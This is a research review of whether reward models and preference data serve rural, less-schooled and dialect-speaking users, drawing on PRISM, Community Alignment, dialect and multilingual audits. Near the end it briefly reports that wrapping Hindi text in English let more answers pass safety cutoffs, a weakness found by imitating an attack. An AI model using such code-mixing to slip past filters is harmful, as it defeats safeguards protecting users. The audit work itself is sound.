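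The theorem gives a minimum loss, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. If a group's tastes are close to everyone else's, ε is small and so is the minimum. The constant is also zero if some feature is absent from every answer, so the theorem guarantees nothing about bottle caps if they never appeared in any model's answer. The theorem also applies to a reward model that doesn't distinguish between the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning separate rewards and tuning for whichever group is worst off, which requires data from that group.

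Weighted sums are a crude picture of a neural network, but a similar result holds without them. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups disagree, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that extra complexity cannot remove. In the fertiliser example with true shares, a pooled model can do no better than predict 50%, for an average training penalty of 0.69 per choice. A model given each rater's group could lower the penalty to 0.57.

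Their proof requires every group to have some minimum share of the data for every prompt. If a group is missing, its share is zero and the guaranteed error from disagreement disappears. In the example, removing the owner's group would lower the pooled model's training penalty from 0.69 to 0.61, because the remaining raters agree with each other more. The reward model would therefore look better on this measure, as it does on the overall agreement rate.

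Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled the size of each group. In one small experiment, they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. They generated preference data in which 80% of the choices favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Tuning the model on a single reward made the reviews more positive but left them longer than the smaller group wanted.

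In a larger experiment, GPT-4 stood in for two groups of human raters. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. As the smaller group's share of the data shrank, the reward model's agreement rate for that group fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4's idea of what suits a schoolchild is a weak proxy for what a low-literacy adult wants. Still, the experiment shows that a single reward model can do worse than chance for a smaller group when the groups differ over reading level.

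### Do tastes in length and register carry over?

Every answer has a length and a layout, even an answer about maize that may share little content with the rated answers. Raters' preferences about these surface features are therefore the most likely to carry over to unfamiliar questions.

The evidence is strongest for length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, cite earlier research showing that raters' choices favour longer answers overall, and then show how much individual raters differ. They examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of cases. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000, they disagreed in 24%. (The researchers left out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.)

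They then read samples of the disagreements and labelled the causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Personal taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |

One of the disputed pairs closely resembles the owner's choice. Someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. So even many people who can read long text for work do not want it. The training data for a reward model built on their ratings includes plenty of votes for short answers, so new raters could correct the weight the model gives to length.

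The evidence is weaker for register, meaning how formal or technical the wording is. The closest category, complexity, explains only a tenth of the disagreements. That figure may understate how much register matters to low-literacy users, because people hired for their reading ability will rarely find an answer too hard.

Standard reward models handle these disagreements among raters badly. *Diverging Preferences* tested them on pairs held back from training and found that they favoured one answer about as decisively where raters had disagreed as where they had agreed. Skywork's reward model, one of the strongest available at the time, gave its preferred answer an average 84% chance of winning where raters agreed, and still 76% where most raters had called the pair a tie.

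Part of the cause is that developers often merge several raters' votes into a single majority label before training. If three raters each prefer A with a probability of 70%, the majority will prefer A 78% of the time. This widens the score gap between A and B from 0.85 to 1.29, and raises the tuned model's odds of producing A rather than B from 4,800:1 to about 400,000:1. Training on each vote separately made the models less extreme, but they still did not distinguish pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

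These tests used new pairs of answers with the same kinds of people. They support the claim that a preference for long answers carries over from questions about necklaces to questions about maize. They did not measure whether long answers suit people who have difficulty reading.

### Too little variety in the candidate answers

If candidate answers varied widely, few features would be completely absent from the data. The Community Alignment project tested how much they vary. Zhang and colleagues at Meta assembled 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", for a YouGov survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose between four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values.

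Most of the answer sets varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each participant's choices gave them a score on both scales.

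The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place each answer on the scales. People's scores varied widely within every country. The models' English answers were almost all at the secular and self-expressive ends of the scales, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. The researchers calculated this figure by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people at or above both. A single unusual model could have raised the percentage, so this method tends to overstate how well the models matched people.

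The 41% leaves out every case where a participant picked Llama's default answer, so it does not mean that the other 59% of people disliked the models' answers. Participants picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, while picking at random would have given 25%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the default usually expressed secular or self-expressive values, so people who leaned that way had two suitable answers to choose from. Even so, most of the Americans' choices went to the kind of answer the models already give. The survey is better evidence that models leave out answers some people want than that most people are unhappy with the answers they get.

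This evidence about rural or low-literacy users is only indirect, because the published results are for whole countries. All the answers were two or three sentences long, so the effect of length couldn't be tested. The scales don't measure reading difficulty either. They may still be relevant to some of these users, since a farmer who can't afford to lose a harvest might well choose answers that stress security.

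The lack of variety also affects training data, because developers usually get candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in its word choice. When the researchers drew four answers this way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the randomness did not reliably help. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% of sets would correspond to about 4% of answers. A developer would then need around 23 answers per prompt, more than any rater will read, to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

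Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers. Their method, negatively correlated sampling, makes a model less likely to produce an answer of a given kind if the set already contains one. They implemented this by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. The models could evidently already write such answers but didn't by default.

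To test whether the extra variety helps training, the researchers made three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. One had independent answers from a single Llama model, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. They then tried to teach each of the four values to two Llama models, using several training methods. The table shows how often the larger model, after fine-tuning and DPO, expressed the value more strongly on new prompts than the original model did, so 50% means it learned nothing.

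| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using 21 models instead of one made almost no difference, because the models all tend to write the same kind of answer. The other training methods gave broadly similar results. When the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples instead of training it, its win rate for survival values was lower with the negatively correlated answers (43%) than with PRISM's original ones (49%), although the paper describes the improvement as universal.

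GPT-4o, rather than a person, made every choice in these training experiments. It picked the answer that best expressed the target value and also judged whether the tuned model had improved. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels on 86% of test pairs for the traditional scale and 78% for the survival scale. One judge was used throughout so that any errors would affect all three datasets alike and the comparison between them would remain fair. But the win rates are for an artificial rater that applied a single criterion and was not subject to fatigue. Real raters from a missing group would be less consistent, so a model would probably learn less from the same number of choices.

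Asking for diverse values also produces variety only in values, and not necessarily an answer that measures in bottle caps or one that a slow reader could finish. A developer could also ask for answers that differ in length, vocabulary and units. This would cost almost nothing, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The reward model could then learn how raters feel about bottle caps, but if most raters were still graduates, it would probably learn that they prefer kilograms.

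## Do rural and less-schooled people prefer different answers?

Leaving rural and less-schooled people out of preference data matters mainly where they would choose differently from the raters, and there is little evidence on how often they would. Field studies in India and Kenya suggest that they often need answers in a different form, such as speech or local words. The studies give little support for the assumption, made in the goat and fertiliser examples, that they want shorter answers. None of the studies had villagers and city residents choose between the same two answers, so we can't tell from them how often the two groups would differ.

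### Value, need and knowledge

People can disagree about an answer for quite different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Value | One farmer wants the biggest harvest, and another refuses chemical fertiliser on principle | Counting both farmers' choices, because no expert can say who is right |
| Need | Both want a big harvest, but one has no scales and needs the dose in bottle caps | Finding out what each farmer can use, by asking or by watching them try |
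| Knowledge | Both want a safe dose, but one picks an answer with a dose that would kill the crop | Having an agronomist check the dose |

Adding raters can make preference data less accurate when they share a mistaken belief. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs, the volunteer health workers who serve India's villages. One ASHA believed that patients should take iron tablets at night after food, but the chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her supervisor, who agreed with her, and she kept to her old advice, although the researchers judged the chatbot correct. If both women had rated that answer for a preference dataset, they would have added two votes against advice the researchers considered correct.

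Local people can also know more than the usual raters. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2025) interviewed the makers of VetBot, an Indian chatbot for livestock owners. When users asked in Tamil about lambs, VetBot sometimes returned treatments for goats, because the word for lamb contains the word for goat. Experts on the project caught the mistake. A herder would probably have caught it too, but a rater who saw only an English translation of the question might not have.

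### What users chose and said

Ramjee and colleagues gave their chatbot to 20 ASHAs and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them, in a rural district of Rajasthan, for three and a half months in 2024. In interviews, the ASHAs preferred the chatbot's detailed answers to their supervisors' brief ones. One who had asked about haemoglobin deficiency said her supervisor would just name the target level and tell her to give the medicine, while the chatbot listed foods to eat, and the detail helped her understand. One of the nurse-midwives also praised the chatbot, but she compared it with Google and complained that Google gives her "the whole Ramayana" (a very long Indian epic) when she wants a short answer. The two women may therefore have agreed about the right length and differed only in what they compared the chatbot with.

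These women were rural, but most were not low-literacy users. Of the 18 ASHAs interviewed, 15 had finished twelfth grade and six of those had degrees, though some found it hard to type or read Hindi. The researchers interviewed only ASHAs who had asked at least ten questions, which left out anyone who had given up early.

Farmers have complained about missing information too. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 800 users of AI farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Most were satisfied, but among those who would not recommend the services, the main reason was that the information was incomplete or not relevant to them. A third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. This is one of the few direct comparisons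 by schooling, and it probably understates the problem, because 30% of the sample had a university or other higher qualification, well above the norm for small farmers.

An answer can be both incomplete and hard to understand. "Apply a split dose of urea" is short, but it leaves out the amount and the dates and uses a term that many people don't know. A longer answer in everyday words could fix both problems. If a reward model learned from these farmers only that length is bad, it would make answers less complete without making them clearer.

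Some answers failed for reasons that better wording could not fix. Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the supplies. They may have wanted the same harvest as everyone else, but they needed a cheaper way to get it. A rater with a salary might never notice that a farmer couldn't afford to follow an answer.

The evidence for speech is better, but it is mostly about how people ask questions rather than which answers they prefer. Of the 1,761 messages the ASHAs sent, 59% were chatbot-suggested questions that they tapped, 27% were spoken and 14% were typed. Their supervisors, who answered questions the chatbot couldn't, typed 97% of their replies. They wanted to revise each reply before sending it, and some felt awkward playing audio in public.

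Maurya's *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) studied people much more like the missing raters. The 315 participants were married women in four rural districts of northern India, and 82% had no more than primary schooling. Each was asked the same ten questions, some about periods and contraception, in one of six formats.

| Format | Average share of questions answered |
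|---|---|
| Volunteer reads from a paper form | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Spoken questions on a web page | 68% |
| Automated phone call in standard Hindi | 74% |
| Phone call with respectful greetings, slower speech and reminders that she can skip questions | 83% |
| The same, plus local dialect and sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

Speech may not explain the whole rise, because the women with the paper form also heard the questions read aloud. Some women may have found it easier to discuss contraception with a machine than with a local volunteer. Only three or four volunteers ran each format, and Maurya did not assign them at random, so one awkward volunteer could have moved a result by several points. The study's evidence on whether women would answer questions is useful to anyone who hopes to collect their judgments, but it did not measure which chatbot answers they would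 choose.

Speech alone is not always the best format. *The State of Speech in HCI*, a 2018 review, describes an earlier comparison of ways to transfer money by phone, from research on rural, novice and low-literacy users. People completed more tasks with a mix of sound and pictures, but they were faster and needed less help with speech alone.

Users also objected to language that was correct but sounded foreign or formal. VetBot's users said its first Tamil voice sounded like "foreign Tamil spoken on BBC Radio", according to Dennison and colleagues, and the developers paid for a more natural one. Testers of the ASHA chatbot, who were field staff and researchers rather than the health workers themselves, found its Hindi "too pure", so the team switched translation systems.

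Trust makes all of these reactions harder to interpret. The ASHAs had learned from the chatbot's welcome messages that the health ministry backed it, and one told the interviewers that whatever the government says is correct. Many stopped checking its answers after a while. When the chatbot asked whether an answer had helped, 96% of replies were yes. People who assume every answer is true can still say which one is clearer, but their approval is weak evidence that an answer is accurate.

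### What designers assumed

Much of what people write about farmers' preferences comes from people who build chatbots. Dennison and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and subject experts from eight projects, who said their users would rather speak than type, use local names for things and can't afford expensive treatments. The interviewees had read chat logs and heard from field staff, so their descriptions deserve some weight. But the descriptions are second-hand and don't show which of two answers a user would have picked.

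Digital Green, a non-profit that runs the advice service FarmerChat, has collected its own preference data. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) assume that farmers need a warm tone and specific instructions. Their example of a specific instruction, to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, is of little use to someone who measures in bottle caps. Four experts, including government advisers, agronomists and trainers of farmers, chose between the answers. They agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on practices, such as whether to use organic or chemical methods. Experts are the right people to check a dose, but they were guessing what tone farmers would prefer and what farmers would find clear, although a trainer who meets farmers every week may guess well.

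In a Japanese project on rice growing, the judges were further removed from the users. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), several language models and crop scientists with PhDs, but no farmers, scored advice on whether busy farmers could understand it quickly during work breaks. Similarly, for *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a WhatsApp adviser that works in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi, the developers instructed their model to be concise and practical. That may suit their users, but the farmers in Kenya and Bihar complained about missing information.

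Institutions sometimes settle questions of value before asking farmers. A FarmerChat expert told Dennison and colleagues that the government of Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, does not want to promote chemical farming. FarmerChat therefore uses only the government's documents there. A farmer there who would happily use chemical fertiliser cannot express that preference by choosing between the chatbot's answers.

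### Whose choices count in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to test how much model rankings depend on who does the choosing. They ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, using 6,669 conversations, then repeated the ranking for separate groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The top ten models also differed between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

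The topic of conversation also changed the ranking. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Groups that ask about different things could therefore rank the models differently even if their tastes were the same. But topic can't explain all the differences in ratings, because people who typed nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", still rated answers differently.

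In a second experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They drew a random group from their US or UK sample and found the model that group rated highest on average. They calculated how well this model would suit other people, using both its average rating and how often people had rated its answers above the others on their screen. They repeated this many times with groups of 10 to 100 people drawn from the whole sample, and with groups of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

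Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the United States, all-male groups tended to pick models that the whole population rated lower than those picked by mixed groups of the same size. People left out of the choice tended to be worse off.

Groups of white Americans made choices that seemed to suit the whole population better than those of mixed groups, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that leaving out non-white people was an improvement. Even the most popular model was the top choice of only 45% of Americans, who each chose among up to four answers.

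The experiment did not test rural residence because PRISM did not record it, and PRISM's 43 early school leavers were too few to make up a group of 100. The experiment also chose between finished chat models rather than training new ones. It shows that leaving a group out can lower the ratings that group gives, but not whether this would happen with rural people or how much their ratings would fall.

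### Differences within groups

Some evidence suggests that group membership matters less than all this implies. In the YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues, individual scores on the two value scales varied widely, but the spread looked much the same in all five countries. They suspect this is because the prompts were about everyday matters and not politics. If Indians and Americans differ so little on average, villagers and city residents of one country might differ even less. The published results don't include a breakdown by education or region, so we can't tell from them whether this is true.

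The way the survey was scored weakens this argument. The scores leave out every choice of Llama's default answer, which Americans picked far more often than Indians did, so they may miss some of the disagreement between the two countries.

Each person's score also rests on very few choices. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which about seven concerned each of the two value scales. After removing the default answers, a typical American had about three choices left per scale. If people had no stable values and picked at random among the three non-default answers, which are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages over three choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.24. So part of the variation within each country is probably noise, but the country averages contain very little noise because each is based on 3,000 people.

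Still, farmers differ among themselves. *AgAsk* (2022) cites research in which most farmers under 40 preferred to send short text-message queries, while older ones preferred to ask full questions. FarmerChat's developers told Dennison and colleagues that men used more technical terms for farm machinery than women did, and that younger farmers were more open to modern methods. A developer who hired a few young men from one village could not assume that older women there shared their preferences.

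But leaving a group out of the data can still do harm when preferences vary widely within each group. Suppose that 45% of city residents and 60% of villagers prefer the shorter of two answers. If the two groups are equally large, knowing where someone lives explains only about 2% of the variation in their choices. Yet a chat model tuned only on city residents' choices would almost always give the longer answer, which only 40% of villagers prefer. If instead 48% of villagers preferred the shorter answer, most people in both places would prefer the longer one, and adding villagers to the data would hardly change what the model writes.

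## Do existing reward models disagree with these users or mark down their language?

If rural and less-schooled people prefer different answers than the raters do, a reward model trained on the raters' choices should predict their choices less accurately. The model could also score answers less reliably when the text is in dialect, in Hindi or badly spelled, which could affect even people who share the raters' preferences. Researchers have tested existing reward models for both problems, but only with proxies such as education, income, English proficiency and dialect. None of the tests below recorded whether anyone lived in a rural area or could read comfortably.

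### Agreement by education and English proficiency

The broadest of these audits uses the PRISM data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran nine open reward models on PRISM's answers and compared the models' scores with the participants' own. They split each set of answers into pairs. A participant who scored three answers 80, 60 and 30 supplies three pairs, and a reward model agrees on a pair if it gives the higher score to the same answer. To compare groups, the researchers took the largest difference between any two groups' agreement rates, written α:

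disparity = max |α(group i) − α(group j)|

If three groups have agreement rates of 62%, 60% and 57%, the disparity is 5 points. That figure doesn't show which group had the lowest rate, so a gap by education could also mean that the model agrees least with graduates.

| Trait | Disparity across the nine models, in points | Models with a significant difference | People in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
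| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 | 3 (some primary school) |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 | 5 (basic) |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 | 20 (non-binary) |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 | 95 (65 and over) |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 | 43 (Middle East) |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 | 3 (Sikh) |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most, and that bias is weaker for education and gender. They suggest this may be because raters are spread fairly evenly across education levels. An even spread is unlikely, since more than nine in ten respondents in the five early rater surveys had a degree.

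They also compared what PRISM's participants said they wanted. Before chatting, each participant scored the importance of qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety from 0 to 100. The groups whose answers diverged most were people under 25 or over 55, unemployed or retired people, followers of folk religions, Black or African participants, and people living in Africa. Early school leavers were not among them. Answers differed significantly by location on eight of the nine items but by education on only three.

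Participants with different levels of education differed most clearly in how much importance they gave to an unspecified "other" quality. The list had no item for length or ease of reading, so participants who cared about either could only have used "other", and we can't tell how many did.

### What 40 early school leavers can show

A small gap in agreement rates can mean that a reward model serves two groups about equally well, or that one group was too small to measure. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

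margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the agreement rate and n is the number of judgments. For rates near 50%, this is about 98/√n points. Only 40 of PRISM's 43 early school leavers appear in the audit's conversation data, and they rated answers to 718 prompts, about 18 each.

That formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but 18 judgments by one person are not. Someone who dislikes lists will repeatedly disagree with a reward model that scores lists highly. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. The last column below assumes that ρ is 5%, which is a guess.

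| Group | People | Rated prompts | Margin if independent | Margin with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some secondary school | 23 | 399 | ±4.9 | ±6.6 |
| Completed primary school | 14 | 254 | ±6.1 | ±8.4 |
| Some primary school | 3 | 65 | ±12.2 | ±17.3 |
| All three together | 40 | 718 | ±3.7 | ±5.0 |
| Basic English | 5 | 93 | ±10.2 | ±13.9 |

These margins treat each rated prompt as one observation. Some prompts produced several pairs, but pairs from the same prompt are not independent, because they share answers and come from the same person. Treating all pairs as independent would make the margins in the fourth column about a third smaller.

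The disparity measure makes the problem worse because it is based on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight education groups, and small groups are the most likely to land at the extremes by chance. Even if a reward model served everyone equally well, chance alone would put the agreement rate of the three people with some primary schooling about 3 to 5 points away from everyone else's on average. Li and colleagues found education gaps of about that size, 2.5 to 6.0 points. These gaps are therefore poor evidence either that reward models fit early school leavers worse or that education doesn't matter.

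The larger gap by English proficiency has a similar weakness, since it may rest on five people. Four models showed a significant difference, but the significance test compares all the proficiency groups at once. A difference of a point or two between PRISM's 820 native speakers and 380 fluent ones could make the result significant, even if the large gap came only from the five people with basic English. The test also treats pairs from the same person as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

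The audit is more informative about people who finished secondary school. It included 191 of them and 605 people with a bachelor's degree, enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between the two groups even after accounting for clustering. Gaps between age groups were no bigger than gaps between education groups, but they were significant in eight models because every age group was large. If people who finished secondary school had differed from graduates by 5 points, the education test would probably have detected it in most models too.

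The audit can rule out a very large gap in agreement for PRISM's 40 early school leavers. Their combined agreement rate was within 6 points of every other education group's, so after allowing for error, the true gap is unlikely to exceed about 11 points. That is well below the 25-point gap in the example at the start, where a reward model did no better than chance for low-literacy users. A gap of 5 points is still possible. Narrowing the margin of error to ±1.5 points would require about 440 early school leavers.

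Even these limits apply only to the kind of people who could take part in PRISM, and only to its short answers.

### Whose opinions score highest?

Another way to compare reward models with groups of people is to give both the same opinion survey. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models and 493 questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center. (Elle, a researcher at Oxford, publishes under a single name.) The reward model scored every possible reply to a question, and a formula turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Elle compared these shares with how people in each of 60 groups had replied:

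alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The distance measures how much of one set of shares would have to move along the scale of replies, and how far, to match the other. Identical shares give an alignment of 1.

The reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. They also closely matched those of people with family incomes under $30,000. This is the opposite of what we would expect if highly educated raters had simply passed on their own opinions.

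Reward models agree more on how they rank income groups than on how they rank education groups. Elle measured this agreement with a correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.91 for income but only 0.42 for education, so a developer who picked a different reward model might get quite a different ranking of education groups.

The good fit may also arise where a reward model has learned no preference among the replies to a question. Such a model gives all the replies similar scores, and so similar shares. If it gives 25% to each of four replies on a scale, its alignment is 0.97 with a group that splits 30/20/20/30 but 0.73 with one that splits 60/20/10/10. It would therefore fit best with the most divided groups. If poorer or less-schooled Americans are more divided on these questions, that could explain part of their good fit.

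Elle ran the models in 2024, and some were small even then. Studies of other kinds of models found different results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared finished chat models with a European survey and found that the models' opinions were closer to those of better-educated and better-off people. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used DPO to tune four models towards the opinions of different groups, with the same amount of training for each group. Tuning worked better for Democrats than for Republicans and for women than for men, but there was no clear difference by education or income. Less-educated people's opinions therefore do not seem harder to learn once they are in the data.

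This evidence doesn't show which answer about a sick goat a less-schooled person would choose. Li and colleagues came slightly closer by having GPT-4o reply to controversial questions as someone from each group, then scoring the replies with a reward model. Replies written as someone who had completed only primary school scored marginally higher than those written as someone with a graduate degree. Replies written as someone with basic English scored lowest of the five proficiency levels. But GPT-4o made up all of these opinions, and its portrayal of people with basic English may be a caricature.

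Telling reward models who is asking had very small effects in all three forms Elle tried: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with its reply. Most models matched the target groups better without these additions. A note saying that the user left school early would probably have done little for these models, which had not been trained to use such notes.

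### What happens to dialect

Dialect in the user's question has different effects from dialect in the answer. If a question in dialect lowers the scores of both answers equally, the difference between them doesn't change, and neither does the tuned chat model. The user is worse off if dialect in the question changes which answer scores higher, or if the user wants an answer in dialect and such answers score lower.

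In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used software to convert every prompt and answer from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language, first changing the grammar and then spelling some words as speakers pronounce them.

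All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often after the texts were converted from mainstream English to African American Language. Their average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Individual drops ranged from 1 to 7 points and were significant for 12 models. In one example, someone asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored an answer containing a PIN higher in African American Language.

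This measures how well the models handle the dialect, not whether its speakers have different preferences. Mire and colleagues assumed that the original preferences still held, so they didn't ask dialect speakers to choose between the answers. The converted text was also somewhat artificial. Dialect speakers rated earlier texts made with the same spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

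Four of the 17 models also appear in the audit by Li and colleagues. The two with the largest gaps by English proficiency lost only 2 points on African American Language, while the other two lost 4 and 7. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer can't substitute one of these tests for the other.

All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions of the texts higher than the ones converted to African American Language. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets with mainstream rewrites, six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference. Some of the penalty on the converted texts may therefore be for awkward writing. However, reward models don't normally score tweets without a prompt, so the human-written pairs don't show that the penalty is harmless.

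Mire and colleagues also found that when the question was in African American Language, all 17 models gave higher average scores to answers in mainstream English than to answers in African American Language. Tuning a chat model on these scores would push it to answer dialect speakers in mainstream English.

It is less clear whether those speakers would mind. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But VetBot's users complained about a voice that sounded like foreign Tamil. People may want a machine to understand their variety of a language without imitating it, and only their choices between actual answers could show how much imitation they want.

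More recent tests suggest that dialect has no consistent effect on scores. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, with the same correct answer following both versions of each problem. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American English. Since the answer never changed, these differences would not by themselves affect tuning.

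Elle also scored single words and word fragments as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The same was true of Appalachian English, which comes from a largely rural region and is the closest thing to a rural dialect in these studies. So the models don't simply penalise dialect words. But "Calculate" is a strange reply to that question in any dialect, so the test may partly measure how formal the words are.

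Stronger reward models may still have these problems. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared the RewardBench scores of 27 models with their results on tests of social bias, and concluded that the two do not always improve together. Outside researchers cannot test most of the reward models that companies use for their commercial chatbots.

### Other languages, mixed languages and simple words

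Many rural people will write to a chatbot in a language other than English, and reward models can favour those languages, at least in their scores. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations for the non-English versions. Languages with fewer web pages to train on tended to receive higher scores, and the correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. English scored lowest, while Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top.

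A uniformly higher score for Hindi doesn't change which of two Hindi answers scores higher. In most languages, the models picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, so the usual accuracy test would not reveal the shift. The shift matters when a developer uses a fixed cutoff, for example to block harmful answers. With the same cutoff for every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In a safety test, one model let through 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. Someone writing in a language with less training data could therefore see more of the answers the filter was meant to block.

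Zhou and colleagues found that the models tended to give higher scores to text they were less certain about, which explains part of the pattern, so a high score doesn't show that a model handles a language well. *mR3* (2025), which introduces a family of multilingual reward models, cites earlier tests in which existing reward models did worse outside English. The prompts and preferences in the 23-language test also all came from an English dataset, so the test shows how the models handle Hindi text but not whether their scores match what a Hindi-speaking farmer would prefer.

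Separate cutoffs for each language, the natural remedy, fail when people mix languages, as many Indians do with Hindi and English. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English sentences, and a language detector labelled 44% of the results as English. The lower English cutoff then applied to text to which the reward model gave high scores, and 75% of it passed instead of the intended 50%. The prompts were built to imitate an attack, but ordinary users who mix languages could trigger the same error by accident. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models become less grammatical, accurate and safe on mixed-language text, but it does not audit reward models.

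There is even less evidence on simple wording. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models on one-word replies. When the question was about the best thing, all ten tended to score common English words higher. If that carried over to whole answers, it would slightly favour plain vocabulary. But a preference for "love" over an obscure word is weak evidence that a model would score "feed the maize twice" above "apply a split dose of urea", and raters' taste for long, thorough answers could easily outweigh it.

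### From dialect to low-literacy writing

The 4-point drop on African American Language may not be a good estimate of the drop for people who write with difficulty, although the two kinds of writing share some features. Both may spell words by sound and leave out words that standard English requires. A reward model trained on little text of either kind could misread both for the same reason.

But African American Language is a complete variety with consistent rules, and many of its speakers read and write well. People who struggle with writing make irregular errors, leave out punctuation and may send a few words instead of several sentences. Some of the bias against African American Language may also come from prejudice against its speakers, which would not extend to everyone who spells badly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models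 gave tweets in African American English lower scores for positive traits than tweets in standard English.

Tests with spelling errors mostly imitate careless typing. *Reward Auditor* (2025) randomly replaces, swaps and deletes characters in users' prompts, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes similar edits, including neighbouring-key typos. Weak spellers are more likely to spell words as they sound. Elle found that African American English lowered language models' accuracy on reasoning problems by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Tests with random typos may therefore understate the trouble that systematic, sound-based spelling causes.

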